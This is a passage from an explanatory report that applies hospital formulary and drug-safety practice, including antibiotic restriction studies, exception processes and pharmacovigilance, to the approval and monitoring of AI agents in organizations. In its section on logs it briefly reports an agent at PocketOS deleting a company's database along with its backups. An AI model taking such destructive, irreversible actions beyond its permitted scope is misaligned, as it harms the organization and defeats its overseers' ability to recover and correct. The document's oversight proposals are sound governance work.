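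Off-label prescribing also has safeguards that this use of an agent lacks. The doctor has medical training and knows the patient, and a pharmacist checks the order. The banker may not know how the agent tends to fail on legal documents, and perhaps nobody else will know about the request. But a new task doesn't give the agent new permissions. If it could only read files and write drafts before, it still can't send the lawsuit summary to anyone.

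Organizations can therefore be fairly lenient about new tasks in tiers 1 and 2, where a person can check the draft before using it. Requiring a request for each one would overwhelm the committee and encourage staff to use unapproved tools. In tiers 3 and 4, staff should keep to the listed tasks. An agent might change hundreds of records before anyone notices that it has misunderstood an unfamiliar job, and an approver who knows invoices may not spot a mistake in a contract.

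An agent's permissions don't determine all of its risks, though. Suppose a manager gives the deal-summary agent 200 job applications and asks it to rank them. The agent still only reads and drafts, so it stays in tier 2, but its ranking may decide who gets an interview. This use would probably count as high-impact under the federal memorandum, and Koch and Wellbrock list employment decisions among the tasks that companies should not start with. Staff should therefore have to make a new request, whatever the agent's tier, if its output would be a main basis for a decision about someone's job, money, health or legal rights.

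## What restriction achieves and what it costs

Limits on who may use a drug are worth having only if they change what doctors do without harming patients. Researchers have studied this most closely for antibiotics, because every unnecessary course costs money and helps resistant bacteria spread. Their results are the best available guide to what will happen when organizations restrict AI agents.

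### Effects on prescribing and on patients

In 2017, Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, released *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*. The review covers 221 studies, 58 of them randomized trials. The reviewers, Davey and colleagues, distinguished two approaches. *Restriction* uses rules, such as required approval, to reduce a doctor's opportunity to prescribe badly. *Enablement* makes good prescribing easier, for example through advice or feedback.

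In 29 randomized trials, hospital interventions raised the share of patients whose treatment followed the hospital's antibiotic policy from 43 to 58 percent. In smaller groups of trials, the length of antibiotic treatment fell by about two days from 11, and patients left the hospital about one day sooner. Eleven percent of patients died whether or not the hospital had intervened. The reviewers rated the evidence on prescribing as high-certainty and the evidence on deaths and length of stay as moderate-certainty.

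Most of the trials behind the 15-point rise tested enablement, so the figure doesn't show what rules achieve alone. When the reviewers analyzed the two approaches separately, each was associated with better compliance, and restriction worked better when the hospital combined it with enablement. Fewer than half of the restriction studies in that analysis combined the two. An agent committee can do so with little extra work. For example, a reviewer who refuses an agent because it can send email could also tell the team that it would pass without that permission, and show them how to remove it.

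Rules may achieve little without follow-up. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* describes a children's hospital in China that restricted its formulary and required approval for some antibiotics. Outpatient antibiotic prescribing did not fall significantly until the hospital also audited doctors and fined them for poor prescribing, after which it fell by 59 percent. The study had no control group and did not measure how the children fared. With AI agents, fines could lead staff to hide what they use, as a ban could.

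### Where the demand goes

In 1995 a 500-bed hospital in Queens, New York, had a growing problem with *Klebsiella*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and other infections. Many strains had become resistant to cephalosporins, a large family of antibiotics. The hospital already required approval for some of these drugs, and in 1996 it extended the requirement to nearly the whole family. *Class Restriction of Cephalosporin Use to Control Total Cephalosporin Resistance* (Rahal, Urban and colleagues, 1998) compared 1995 with 1996. Cephalosporin use fell by 80 percent, and cases of the resistant *Klebsiella* by 44 percent.

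But doctors turned to another powerful antibiotic, imipenem. *Antibiotic controls* (Muder, 1999) reports that its use rose by 141 percent, even though it too required approval. Cases of imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas*, another bacterium, rose by 69 percent. Muder quotes an editorial that compared the result to "squeezing a balloon".

Rahal and colleagues still considered the policy a success because other antibiotics worked against all but one of the imipenem-resistant samples. Muder found the overall effect hard to judge because Rahal's team did not report infection rates, deaths from infection or total antibiotic use. The study also had no comparison hospital. Restriction doesn't always move resistance elsewhere. *Antimicrobial stewardship* cites a survey of 22 institutions in which those that restricted carbapenems, the group that includes imipenem, had less carbapenem-resistant *Pseudomonas*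 than the others. The outcome probably depends on which drugs doctors use instead.

If a bank refuses an agent that answers client email, some employees will go back to writing replies themselves. Others may paste the emails into a chatbot on a personal account, where the bank has no contract and no logs. The Queens hospital could see the rise in imipenem use because its own pharmacy supplied the drug, but the bank would have no record of the chatbot use. If it tracked only the refused agent, it would see use fall to zero and might conclude that the refusal had worked.

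Before refusing an agent, a committee should ask what the team requesting it will do instead. If the team is likely to use an unreviewed tool with access to the same data, admitting the agent with tight conditions may be safer than refusing it. Refusal is still useful when the substitute can't do the most serious harm. A personal chatbot can leak an email, but it can't send money from the organization's bank account, so refusing a payment agent removes the worst risk.

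### Approval beforehand or review afterward

Hospitals can require approval before a doctor starts an antibiotic, or let the doctor start it and have a specialist review the treatment a few days later. The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania switched from the first method to the second for three common antibiotics in June 2009. *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Mehta et al., 2014) compares the two years before the switch with the two years after, covering 55,336 patients.

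Before the hospital switched from prior authorization to audit with feedback, the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics against one major group of bacteria was falling each month by 4 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days. Afterward it rose by 0.8 a month, and hospital stays grew longer, according to Jenkins (2015) in *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback*. Jenkins cautions that something else at the hospital may have changed, because the use of antifungal drugs also began to rise, although these needed approval throughout.

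A later crossover trial had the opposite result. Two teams of hospital doctors worked under approval and two under review, then swapped after four months. Antibiotic use fell under review and stayed roughly level under approval. Approval did lead to better first choices. On the first day, treatment broke the hospital's guidelines for 34 percent of patients under approval and 57 percent under review. But review led doctors to correct their choices later, and by the third day the figures were 41 and 36 percent.

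Strict approval may also be more than a small organization can manage. Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, planned to test it at four hospitals in North Carolina, but the hospitals judged it unworkable. They agreed to a milder version in which the doctor could give the first dose without approval but needed a pharmacist's approval to continue. The study compared this with a pharmacist's review after 72 hours. Antibiotic use fell by about 4 percent under review, compared with earlier periods at the same hospitals, but did not fall under the milder form of approval. Pharmacists found 41 percent of prescriptions inappropriate at 72 hours, compared with 20 percent after the first dose, probably because test results had come back by then.

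Whether an organization should approve an agent before or after it starts work depends on how much damage the agent could do in the meantime. An agent that makes payments needs approval beforehand, because a review three days after it has paid the wrong supplier comes too late. Reviewers can better judge an agent that writes drafts after two weeks of work, when they can read its drafts instead of relying on the requester's predictions. An organization with few reviewers could let a team start such an agent after a short check of the agent's permissions, then require approval to continue after two weeks.

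### What insurers' limits did to patients

Insurers have formularies too, but these list the drugs the insurer will pay for, not the drugs a hospital stocks. Under a *closed* formulary, as Ciccarello and colleagues explain, a patient's drug benefit covers only the listed drugs. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay may go home with nothing, whereas a hospital that restricts a drug must still treat the patient with something else. The hospital also sees at least some of the consequences on its own wards, while an insurer that covers only drugs may never learn that the patient ended up in an emergency room at someone else's expense.

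The best-known claim that insurers' formularies backfire comes from *Intended and Unintended Consequences of HMO Cost Containment Strategies*, a 1996 study by Horn, Sharkey and colleagues. For a year, they followed 12,997 patients with five conditions, including asthma and high blood pressure, at six health maintenance organizations (insurers that provide care through their own network of doctors). Among similarly ill patients, those under stricter formularies had more doctor visits, emergency room visits and hospital stays. Patients under the strictest formularies often used twice as much care as those with no formulary.

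The Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy, whose members run such formularies, objected that nobody had measured the plans before they adopted formularies. The trade magazine Managed Care reports that the academy called this the study's "greatest flaw". The objection is a good one, because the study covered nearly 13,000 patients but only six plans, and only one of those had no formulary. If that plan had better doctors or a healthier neighborhood, its patients would have needed less care anyway. Horn and colleagues adjusted for severity of illness and for other cost controls, but with six plans they could not rule out every such difference.

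The evidence from New Hampshire is stronger, though it concerns a blunter policy. The state's Medicaid program capped patients at three paid prescriptions a month. Soumerai, Avorn and colleagues found in *Payment Restrictions for Prescription Drugs under Medicaid* (1987) that prescriptions fell by 30 percent, but did not change in New Jersey, which had no cap. Patients cut back most on drugs that the researchers classed as ineffective (58 percent), but they also filled 28 percent fewer prescriptions for insulin. When the state replaced the cap with a $1 charge per prescription, it saved about as much money, and most prescriptions returned to nearly their old level.

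*Effects of a limit on Medicaid drug-reimbursement benefits* (1994) followed 268 of the state's patients with schizophrenia. During the 11 months of the cap, they took fewer psychiatric drugs and made one or two more visits a month to community mental health centers. Their use of emergency mental health services rose sharply, though hospital admissions did not. The extra care cost an average of $1,530 per patient, 17 times the roughly $90 the state saved on their drugs. Most of these effects disappeared when the cap ended, which is strong evidence that the cap caused them.

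No committee had chosen which drugs patients should give up, so this was not a formulary. An organization would make the same mistake if it limited each department to three agents or gave every team the same small budget for AI. Departments would drop some useless agents and some that they depend on, whereas a committee that judges agents individually can at least try to tell them apart.

Later reviews disagree about how insurers' restrictions affect patients. *The Effect of Formulary Restrictions on Patient and Payer Outcomes* (Park, Raza and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 59 studies of rules that require approval or make patients try a cheaper drug first. Drug use fell in more than 90 percent of the results that measured it. But of 164 results on patients' health, use of care and costs, 51 percent were unfavorable and 40 percent favorable. These tallies count trivial and serious changes equally,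 and only one of the 59 studies was a randomized trial. A review of policies that exclude drugs from coverage altogether, summarized by the trade site AJMC, was more reassuring. Of its 44 measures of patient outcomes, 29 showed no effect and seven showed a benefit.

### When a review costs more than it saves

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) examines how insurers' approval rules affect drug use. Medicare randomly assigns many people on low incomes to a drug plan if they don't choose one, and plans differ in which drugs need approval, so the study compares similar people who faced different rules for the same drug. Requiring approval cut a drug's use by 26.9 percent. About half of the patients who would otherwise have taken it got a related drug, and the other half got none.

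Brot and colleagues estimate that these approval rules reduced drug spending by $96 per person per year and cost about $10 in paperwork. But if plans required approval for every drug, the extra paperwork would cost more than the extra approvals saved. Insurers had mostly picked expensive drugs with few regular users, so the rules burdened few people who would have qualified anyway. The effect on health was too uncertain to tell whether patients were better or worse off.

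An organization can make the same comparison for agents. Suppose a review costs *c*. In a share *d* of cases it prevents a loss that averages *L*. In a share *g* of cases it makes a team give up on a useful agent worth *V*. The review is worth doing if

*dL* > *c* + *gV*.

Suppose a full review costs $1,000 in staff time, prevents a loss in 2 percent of cases, and drives away 10 percent of requests, each worth $5,000. The average cost per request, including lost requests, is $1,500, so the losses the review prevents must average more than $75,000 to justify it. A payment agent could cause a loss that large, but an agent that summarizes published reports probably couldn't. A short check that costs $50 and drives away only 1 percent of requests would pay for itself if it prevented a $5,000 loss in 2 percent of cases.

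The term *gV* is easy to forget because the committee, like an insurer, doesn't bear it. The committee hears about incidents, but the lost hours show up in the budgets of the departments it turned down. It should ask those departments what they lost because of the refusal.

Brot and colleagues compare their results with research on other bureaucratic hurdles and suggest that paperwork screens people better when it collects information about the case than when it relies on the burden alone. A long request form for AI agents would discourage busy people, who aren't necessarily the careless ones, so the form should include only questions whose answers could change the decision.

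### Delay and evasion

Cochrane found one randomized trial and six other studies that raised concerns that restriction delays treatment and damages trust between infection specialists and ward doctors. The reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty and called for more research. *What every intensivist must know about antimicrobial stewardship* describes restriction as risky in intensive care, where patients need antibiotics promptly. Winters and colleagues found in 2010 that approval requirements delayed first doses.

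Some doctors also appear to time their orders for restricted antibiotics for the hours when they don't need approval (LaRosa and colleagues, 2007). The pattern doesn't establish any one doctor's motive, since some patients do get worse in the evening. But it suggests that organizations should look for evasion wherever a rule doesn't apply. If an organization exempts pilots and purchases under $500 from review, it should expect many long pilots and many agents bought through monthly subscriptions just under $500.

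Waiting for an agent is rarely dangerous, but it gives staff time to find another way to get what they need, and a small rise in requests can make the wait much longer. Suppose reviewers can decide 20 requests a month. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the average time from request to decision is 1/(20 − *r*) months, where *r* is the number of requests a month. At 16 requests a month, the committee has capacity to spare and the average is about a week. At 19, it is a full month.

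Reviewers should also expect requests that make an agent sound safer than it is. A team might describe an agent that pays invoices as one that "assists with invoice processing". It might split a risky agent into two requests, one for an agent that reads client email and one for an agent that sends messages, and connect them once both are approved. Or it might ask for read-only access and add a permission later. Some of this will be innocent, because people describe what they intend an agent to do and forget what else it could do.

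The best protection is to check the account itself. Reviewers can export the list of permissions from each system the agent uses, compare it with the request, and ask which other agents it exchanges work with. They should repeat the comparison a few weeks after admission, because by then a team that planned to add something will probably have done so.

### How hospitals grant exceptions

A hospital's list can't cover every patient's needs, so Ciccarello and colleagues want every formulary system to have an exception process that promptly provides unlisted drugs to patients who need them. Their suggested approval criteria carry over to agents fairly well.

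| Reason for a hospital exception | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to the listed drug | The approved agent can't lawfully or safely handle this team's data |
| The listed drug has failed | The team tried the approved agent and recorded its errors |
| No listed drug treats the condition | No approved agent does the task, and the team needs it only once |

Neither list includes preference for another product. A team that just prefers a rival agent can request its admission in the ordinary way.

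Many requests never need an exception because the pharmacist can supply a substitute. Under *therapeutic interchange*, the committee approves in advance a list of drugs that differ chemically but should work equally well. When a doctor orders a drug that isn't on the formulary, the pharmacist can dispense its approved equivalent without calling, though the doctor can opt out. An agent committee could publish a similar list, so that someone who asks for an unapproved meeting assistant gets an account with the approved one the same day. This would keep staff away from unreviewed tools more effectively than a refusal would. However, two agents that produce similar summaries may handle data very differently, so the committee should compare their permissions and data terms before treating them as equivalent.

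Ciccarello and colleagues also recommend guidelines for unlisted drugs that are dangerous, expensive or complicated to prepare. Similarly, an agent admitted as an exception should still be subject to the conditions for its tier. If an unlisted agent can email clients, for example, a person should approve each message.

### An urgent path and a log

Suppose a bank learns on a Friday evening that a supplier's security breach may have exposed client files. Its security team wants to use an unlisted agent to search 200,000 log files over the weekend, but the committee doesn't meet for another three weeks.

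Hospitals face similar problems during drug shortages, when they may have to change a policy before the committee can approve it. Ciccarello and colleagues accept this, but they want a shortage update on the agenda of every meeting so that the committee learns of each change. The bank could adopt the same principle with the following rules:

- A reviewer is on call at all hours and answers within four hours. A second person from outside the requesting team must agree.
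- The team must explain what harm the delay would cause. A client's deadline may qualify, but the end of a vendor's discount doesn't.
- The agent gets the least access that will do the job. Here, that is read-only access to a copy of the logs, with no way to send anything out.
- Permission ends automatically after seven days, and only the committee can extend it.
- The committee reviews the case at its next meeting, including what the agent actually did.

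The on-call reviewer should not be able to approve tier 5 actions, such as deleting live databases, because people are most likely to make mistakes in an emergency.

The short expiry date discourages teams from using this path to avoid the queue, because a team that wants an agent permanently still has to request admission. The on-call reviewer can also refuse anything the team could have foreseen a month earlier.

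Every exception, urgent or not, should go into one log. Ciccarello and colleagues want hospitals to use the exception process to track trends in unlisted drugs, and an organization can do the same for agents if its log records more than the decision. For the bank's weekend search, the entry would include the security team and the person responsible, the agent and its version, why no listed agent was suitable, the access granted, the expiry date, the result, and how many hours the request took to answer. The log should also include refusals and what the team did instead. If three teams in one quarter ask for an agent that can read scanned contracts, the committee should review one for the list without waiting for a formal request.

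### Signs that the gate is too tight or too loose

Antibiotic researchers count deaths and days in the hospital as well as prescriptions, because a fall in prescribing could hide harm to patients. An agent committee also needs figures on both kinds of failure. The thresholds below are starting points that each organization should adjust.

| Figure | Sign that the gate is too tight | Sign that it is too loose |
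|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | One request in ten takes more than a month | Full reviews of payment agents finish the same day |
| Results of review | Many refused agents succeed on appeal | Reviewers almost never refuse an agent or change its conditions |
| Exceptions | Several teams need the same one | Teams renew exceptions instead of requesting admission |
| Unregistered agents | Most do jobs that the committee has refused or delayed | Managers know about them and let them run |
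| Incidents | Most involve unregistered agents | Most involve admitted agents working within their conditions |

If reviewers rarely refuse a request, they may be careless, or requesters may have learned what gets approved. To find out which, the committee can give a second reviewer a sample of old requests without the original decisions. If the second reviewer would have refused several that the first admitted, the standard has become less strict.

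Mistaken refusals are harder to detect than mistaken admissions. When the committee admits a bad agent, somebody eventually finds an error such as a wrong payment, but nobody learns how a refused agent would have performed. The committee could test a few refused agents in a parallel run to see how many it should have admitted.

### Whether vetting AI works

No published study appears to have measured whether vetting AI tools or agents improved an organization's results. Hospitals have described their AI committees and counted what those committees approved, but they haven't compared incidents or patient outcomes with those of similar hospitals without one. The case for an agent formulary therefore depends on reasoning and on evidence about drugs.

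A large company could measure the effects of a review by introducing it in stages. With 20 departments, it could start with five chosen at random, add five more every three months, and compare the departments that have the review with those still waiting for it. It could also randomly assign low-risk requests to a full review or a short check, following the example of the Medicare lottery.

The company would have to choose its measures carefully. Once a review exists, staff are more likely to report problems, so recorded incidents may rise even if agents have become safer. Better measures would be ones that don't depend on staff reports, such as payments the company had to reverse, records it restored from backup, and hours each team spent on the task. Disasters on the scale of a deleted database will probably be too rare for one company to detect a difference, so several would have to pool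 their results.

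## Monitoring after admission

Most of the trials behind a drug's approval enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. Such trials will usually miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, and they can't reveal one that takes two years to develop. Hospitals therefore keep checking drugs after listing them. An organization has the same reason to keep checking an agent after admitting it, because a pilot is also small and short.

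### Safety problems found after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications. By February 2017, 71 of the drugs (32 percent) had had at least one of these events. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

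Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The rest were 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, so monitoring mostly gave doctors information on how to use a drug more safely while it stayed on the market. Similarly, most problems that an agent committee finds after admission will probably call for narrowing the agent's task or adding a check rather than removing the agent.

Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, the pathway the FDA used for aducanumab. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took a safety action on 36 of them (69 percent), after a median of 2.2 years. That share isn't comparable with the 32 percent Downing and colleagues found, because they left out ordinary additions to a label's warnings and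 this study counted them. Both results still fit the idea that products approved on less evidence bring more surprises later. If an organization admits an agent after a short pilot because a department is in a hurry, it should watch that agent more closely.

### How hospitals look for harm

A *medication-use evaluation* is a planned check of whether staff use a drug according to set criteria. For a new antibiotic, a pharmacist might check the records of the last 100 patients who received it to count how many had an infection the drug is listed for and how many got the right dose for their kidney function. If the results are poor, the hospital can retrain staff or change the electronic order form, then repeat the count. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend doing the first evaluation 6 to 12 months after listing, and further ones for older drugs that are expensive, heavily used or prone to problems.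 These evaluations find misuse, but they can miss harm that occurs even when doctors use the drug exactly as the committee intended.

Hospitals also rely on voluntary reports. Nurses and doctors file reports when they suspect a drug has hurt a patient, and the drug committee reviews them along with near misses and safety reports from other organizations. Voluntary reporting costs little and can reveal a harm nobody thought to look for, but someone has to notice the harm, suspect the drug and find time to fill in the form.

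The third method is to search patients' charts for warning signs, called *triggers*. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) describe a version from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a nonprofit, in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, check the records of discharged patients for triggers such as an abnormal lab result, an order to stop a drug or a dose of an antidote. A trigger doesn't prove harm, since doctors stop drugs for many reasons, so the reviewer reads that part of the record more closely. A physician makes the final judgment.

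### How much voluntary reporting misses

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94 percent had not. Doctors in general practice reported serious reactions somewhat more often than others, but in the hospital studies that looked at serious reactions separately, the median was still 95 percent unreported.

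Classen and colleagues compared three ways of finding adverse events in the same 795 patient records, which came from three American hospitals with strong safety programs. They found 393 events, including infections and surgical injuries as well as drug reactions. The trigger search found 354 of them, an automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reports accounted for four.

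The tool grew out of Classen's earlier work, and several of the coauthors held posts at the institute that developed it. But other studies also found that triggers detect far more harm than voluntary reports do. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, triggers designed for antifungal drugs detected harm at 37 times the rate of the hospital's voluntary reports. A 2016 review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* concluded that voluntary reports catch about 4 percent of what a trigger search finds.

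Hospitals detect more harm when they combine several methods. The US health department's inspector general identified Medicare patients who had been harmed in the hospital in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether any of their reporting or surveillance systems had recorded it. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the 154 hospitals had missed 49 percent of the 266 events, and that another 16 percent were unclear. The share missed was 86 percent in the inspector general's 2012 report, according to TechTarget.

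Hospital staff didn't record many of the events because they didn't consider them harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes this largely to narrow definitions, and adds that the hospitals investigated few of the events they did record. An organization with AI agents can avoid the first problem by defining harm broadly, for example as any agent action that someone had to undo, correct or apologize for. It should also ask for reports of near misses, such as a wrong message that an employee stopped before it went out.

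### The arithmetic of a rare harm

Suppose the bank admits an agent that answers routine client emails, such as requests for an account statement, and an employee must approve each reply before the agent sends it. The agent sends 30,000 replies a year. On average, it attaches another client's statement to one in 10,000 replies and the employee doesn't notice.

If the agent causes harm in a fraction *p* of *n* uses, and people report a fraction *r* of those cases, the expected number of reports is *npr*. If cases are independent, the chance of at least one report is close to 1 − *e*^(−*npr*). The table gives the results for the bank's first year.

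| | Every case reaches the bank | One case in twenty does |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of reports | 3 | 0.15 |
| Chance of at least one report | 95% | 14% |
| Chance of at least three reports | 58% | 0.05% |

At the reporting rate that Hazell and Shakir found for drugs, the bank would most likely receive no reports all year and conclude that the agent was safe. It would have to run the agent for 20 years to have a 95 percent chance of receiving even one report. The last row matters because a single report often looks like an isolated accident. If the bank investigates only after three reports, it has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of investigating in the first year.

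The bank's chance of receiving at least one report depends heavily on the reporting rate. In the middle half of the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, between 2 and 18 percent of reactions were reported. At those rates, the bank would have a 6 to 42 percent chance of receiving at least one report. Clients may well complain more readily about being sent a stranger's bank statement than doctors report a rash, but they are less likely to notice a reply that quotes a slightly wrong fee.

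Agent failures can also come in clusters. If a supplier's update makes the agent mix up clients who share a surname, 50 wrong statements might go out in a day, and somebody will surely complain. The calculation matters most for harms that stay rare and scattered.

### Drug-safety monitoring applied to AI

Researchers have adapted the word for drug-safety monitoring, pharmacovigilance, to AI. In *Making AI Safety Routine*, Bhagavathula and Williams (2026) define *algorithmovigilance* as the systematic monitoring of algorithms for their expected and unexpected effects on health. They acknowledge that earlier proposals remained largely conceptual. They propose that hospitals validate each tool locally, monitor it continuously, keep a registry that links model versions to uses and outcomes, and report to national repositories. The registry is most relevant to a formulary because it would let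 a hospital see whether errors rose after a particular update.

There is little evidence on how well any of this works. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that the strongest evidence on monitoring AI in live use came from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted toward radiology. Even specialists have been slow to start monitoring. A radiology team described in *State of the AI* formed in 2019 to build algorithms and put them into clinical use, but did not start monitoring them in earnest until 2024.

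In March 2026 the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy published a more practical paper, *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). It explains why hospitals' existing reporting systems are likely to miss harm from AI. Patients and their families are often the first to notice when something goes wrong, but they seldom know that AI played a part in their care. Clinicians may not know either, or may attribute the harm to something else. An update can also introduce a new fault into a tool that staff have learned to trust.

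Duke Health, Duke University's hospital system, has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report. When someone flags an event, a clinician who specializes in AI and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation. They work with the tool's two owners, one for its clinical use and one for the model. Less serious issues, such as complaints that a tool disrupts the staff's work, go into a separate record. Dashboards show leaders how often each tool causes problems, how serious the problems are and where they occur.

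This is a sensible design because staff don't have to learn a second system. But the flag works only if someone files a report and suspects that AI was involved. The paper gives no figures on how many events Duke has caught this way, and Economou works in the Duke program it describes.

The latest national figures come from a 2024 survey of American hospitals, reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). It found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems. Of those, 79 percent evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, and 58 percent did so for all or most of them. Another 18 percent didn't know. About half of the hospitals contacted responded, usually through their chief information officer. A hospital that checked its models once a year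 could have given the same answer as one that checked them daily.

The share of these hospitals using predictive AI for billing rose from 36 to 61 percent in a year, the fastest growth of any use in the survey. Some AI committees, such as UW Health's, do not review billing models, so use may be growing fastest where oversight is weakest. The survey covered models that classify people or give them a risk score, and nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for agents.

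### What a log can show

An agent is much easier to monitor than a drug in one respect, because it acts through software that can record every step, including the files it opens, the tools it uses, the messages it sends and who approved them. A doctor has to infer a drug's effects from symptoms and blood tests, which the disease may also affect. Once patients go home, the hospital may not know whether they take the drug.

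The bank's greatest advantage over a hospital comes after the first report of an error. If a client reports receiving someone else's statement, the bank can search all 30,000 replies for attachments whose account number doesn't match the recipient, and may know by the end of the day how many other clients were affected. It can also run the same emails through the agent again with a different instruction or model version to find out what causes the error, whereas a hospital can't repeat a patient's illness to see whether another drug would have been safer.

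But the log doesn't label the wrong statement as wrong. Its entry has a recipient, an attachment, a time and an approval, just like the entry for a correct one. A reviewer can detect the harm only by comparing the entry with a separate record of who owns the account. Other harms leave even less trace. If a client mentions in passing that a card has been stolen and the agent replies only to the question about fees, the log contains a polite and accurate answer. The reviewer would have to read the client's email to see what the agent should have done.

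Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for financial firms, that an agent can also keep giving similar answers while the reasoning behind them shifts. Monitoring only the output can miss this, so they suggest comparing the agent's written reasoning with a baseline from validated runs. In their simulation of 17 agents, this method flagged every agent whose reasoning had drifted and none of the validated agents that had stayed the same. The method isn't enough on its own, because the test was a simulation and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to its answer.

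An organization should store the logs where the agent can't change or delete them. When the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database, the deletion also erased the backups, and it would have erased a log kept in the same place. The logs will include confidential material the agent has read, so few people should have access to them.

### A monitoring plan for an agent

The organization should write the monitoring plan before the agent starts work. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a 2026 viewpoint, recommends this for medical AI, with a plan that covers baseline performance, alert thresholds, the people responsible and criteria for reverting to an earlier version. If the bank waits for the first results, the agent's supporters will be tempted to set the thresholds just above them.

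A plan for the client email agent might look like this:

| Part | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Action log | Records every email and file the agent reads, every draft, every approval and every reply sent |
| Human review | A second employee checks 50 random replies a month, plus any that a trigger flags |
| Outcome measures | Counts corrections, complaints and repeat questions from clients, and compares them with the three months before launch |
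| Reporting channel | Gives staff a report button in the email program and tells clients in each reply how to reach a person |
| Owner | Names the head of client services, with a deputy |
| Thresholds | Lists the results that require action, who must act and how soon |

**Human review** needs both random samples and triggers because they find different problems. Checking 50 random replies a month means checking 600 a year, which takes 50 hours at five minutes each. If one reply in 100 contains an error, a year's sample will include about six errors, but it has only a 6 percent chance of including any of the misdirected statements.

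Triggers flag the replies most likely to be harmful. For this agent, they could include an account number that doesn't match the recipient, a client who writes back within an hour, an employee who sends a correction, and an attempt to open a file the agent has no permission to read. If these triggers flag 300 replies a year, including two thirds of the misdirected statements, the reviewer has an 86 percent chance of finding at least one of those statements in 25 hours of work. The random sample is still necessary because triggers only catch the kinds of failure that someone has thought of.

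If the log suggests that employees approve replies without reading them, the reviewer should insert a few drafts with deliberate errors to see who notices, and make sure none of these drafts reaches a client.

**Outcome measures** should show whether the work improved, not just whether the agent followed its instructions. An agent told to answer every email within a minute could do so and still leave clients so confused that they telephone instead. Organizations need to choose these measures themselves because there is little agreement on them. In a 2026 survey of 25 health system executives, 92 percent said they evaluated third-party AI tools before deployment, but the executives had no strong consensus on how to measure success (*Survey: Health System AI Validation Methods Vary Widely*, Healthcare Innovation).

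The reporting channel has to reach people who never use the agent. Clients can't report a fault in an agent they don't know about, so each reply should include a note that AI drafted it. Job applicants and suppliers should likewise be told when an agent handles their cases. For staff, Joyce and colleagues suggest something as simple as a thumbs-down button. Staff should also hear what happened to their reports, or they will stop sending them.

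Each agent should have one owner. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74 percent of hospitals with predictive AI said several people or bodies were accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Extra reviewers can catch more errors, but each may assume that someone else is reading the results. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to reassign responsibility whenever an owner changes jobs, which is easy to forget when the agent seems to be running well.

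### Choosing thresholds

Some events, such as a confirmed case of a client's data going to a stranger, should trigger action the first time they happen. The plan should specify who may suspend the agent. For minor errors, the bank needs a threshold for action, and it should work out in advance how often that threshold will cause a false alarm.

Suppose the bank accepts minor errors, such as an outdated phone number, in 2 percent of replies, so it expects one in each monthly sample of 50. If it investigates whenever the reviewer finds three or more, chance alone will set off an investigation in about 8 percent of months, or roughly once a year. If the true error rate rises to 8 percent, the bank has a 77 percent chance of noticing in the first month. A threshold of two would catch the change sooner but would cause a false alarm about every four months.

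Automated alerts need the same care, because staff who receive too many false warnings will soon ignore the real ones. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that a common way of setting the limits for their drift monitor would have falsely flagged roughly 90 percent of unchanged high-risk agents. The cause was a mismatch in sample sizes, which they fixed by setting the limits with the same calculation that the live monitor uses.

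The agent's equivalent of the medication-use evaluation should come much sooner than six months after admission, because this agent would have sent 15,000 replies by then. The bank could do the first evaluation after a month and then one every quarter. The reviewer would check whether staff use the agent only for the listed task, whether its account still has only the permissions the committee approved, and whether the plan's measures have produced any useful information.

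### Sharing reports between organizations

In the calculation above, the bank had a 14 percent chance of at least one report in a year. If 20 banks used the same agent equally often and pooled their reports, they would have 600,000 replies a year and a 95 percent chance of at least one report. Small organizations gain the most from pooling, because on their own they might not see a rare fault until it does serious damage.

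The US government monitors vaccine safety by collecting reports of suspected reactions from across the country and checking whether any reaction appears more often than usual. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid vaccines. They propose similar systems for AI, in which anyone affected by a particular product can report a bad experience and an administrator looks for patterns in the reports.

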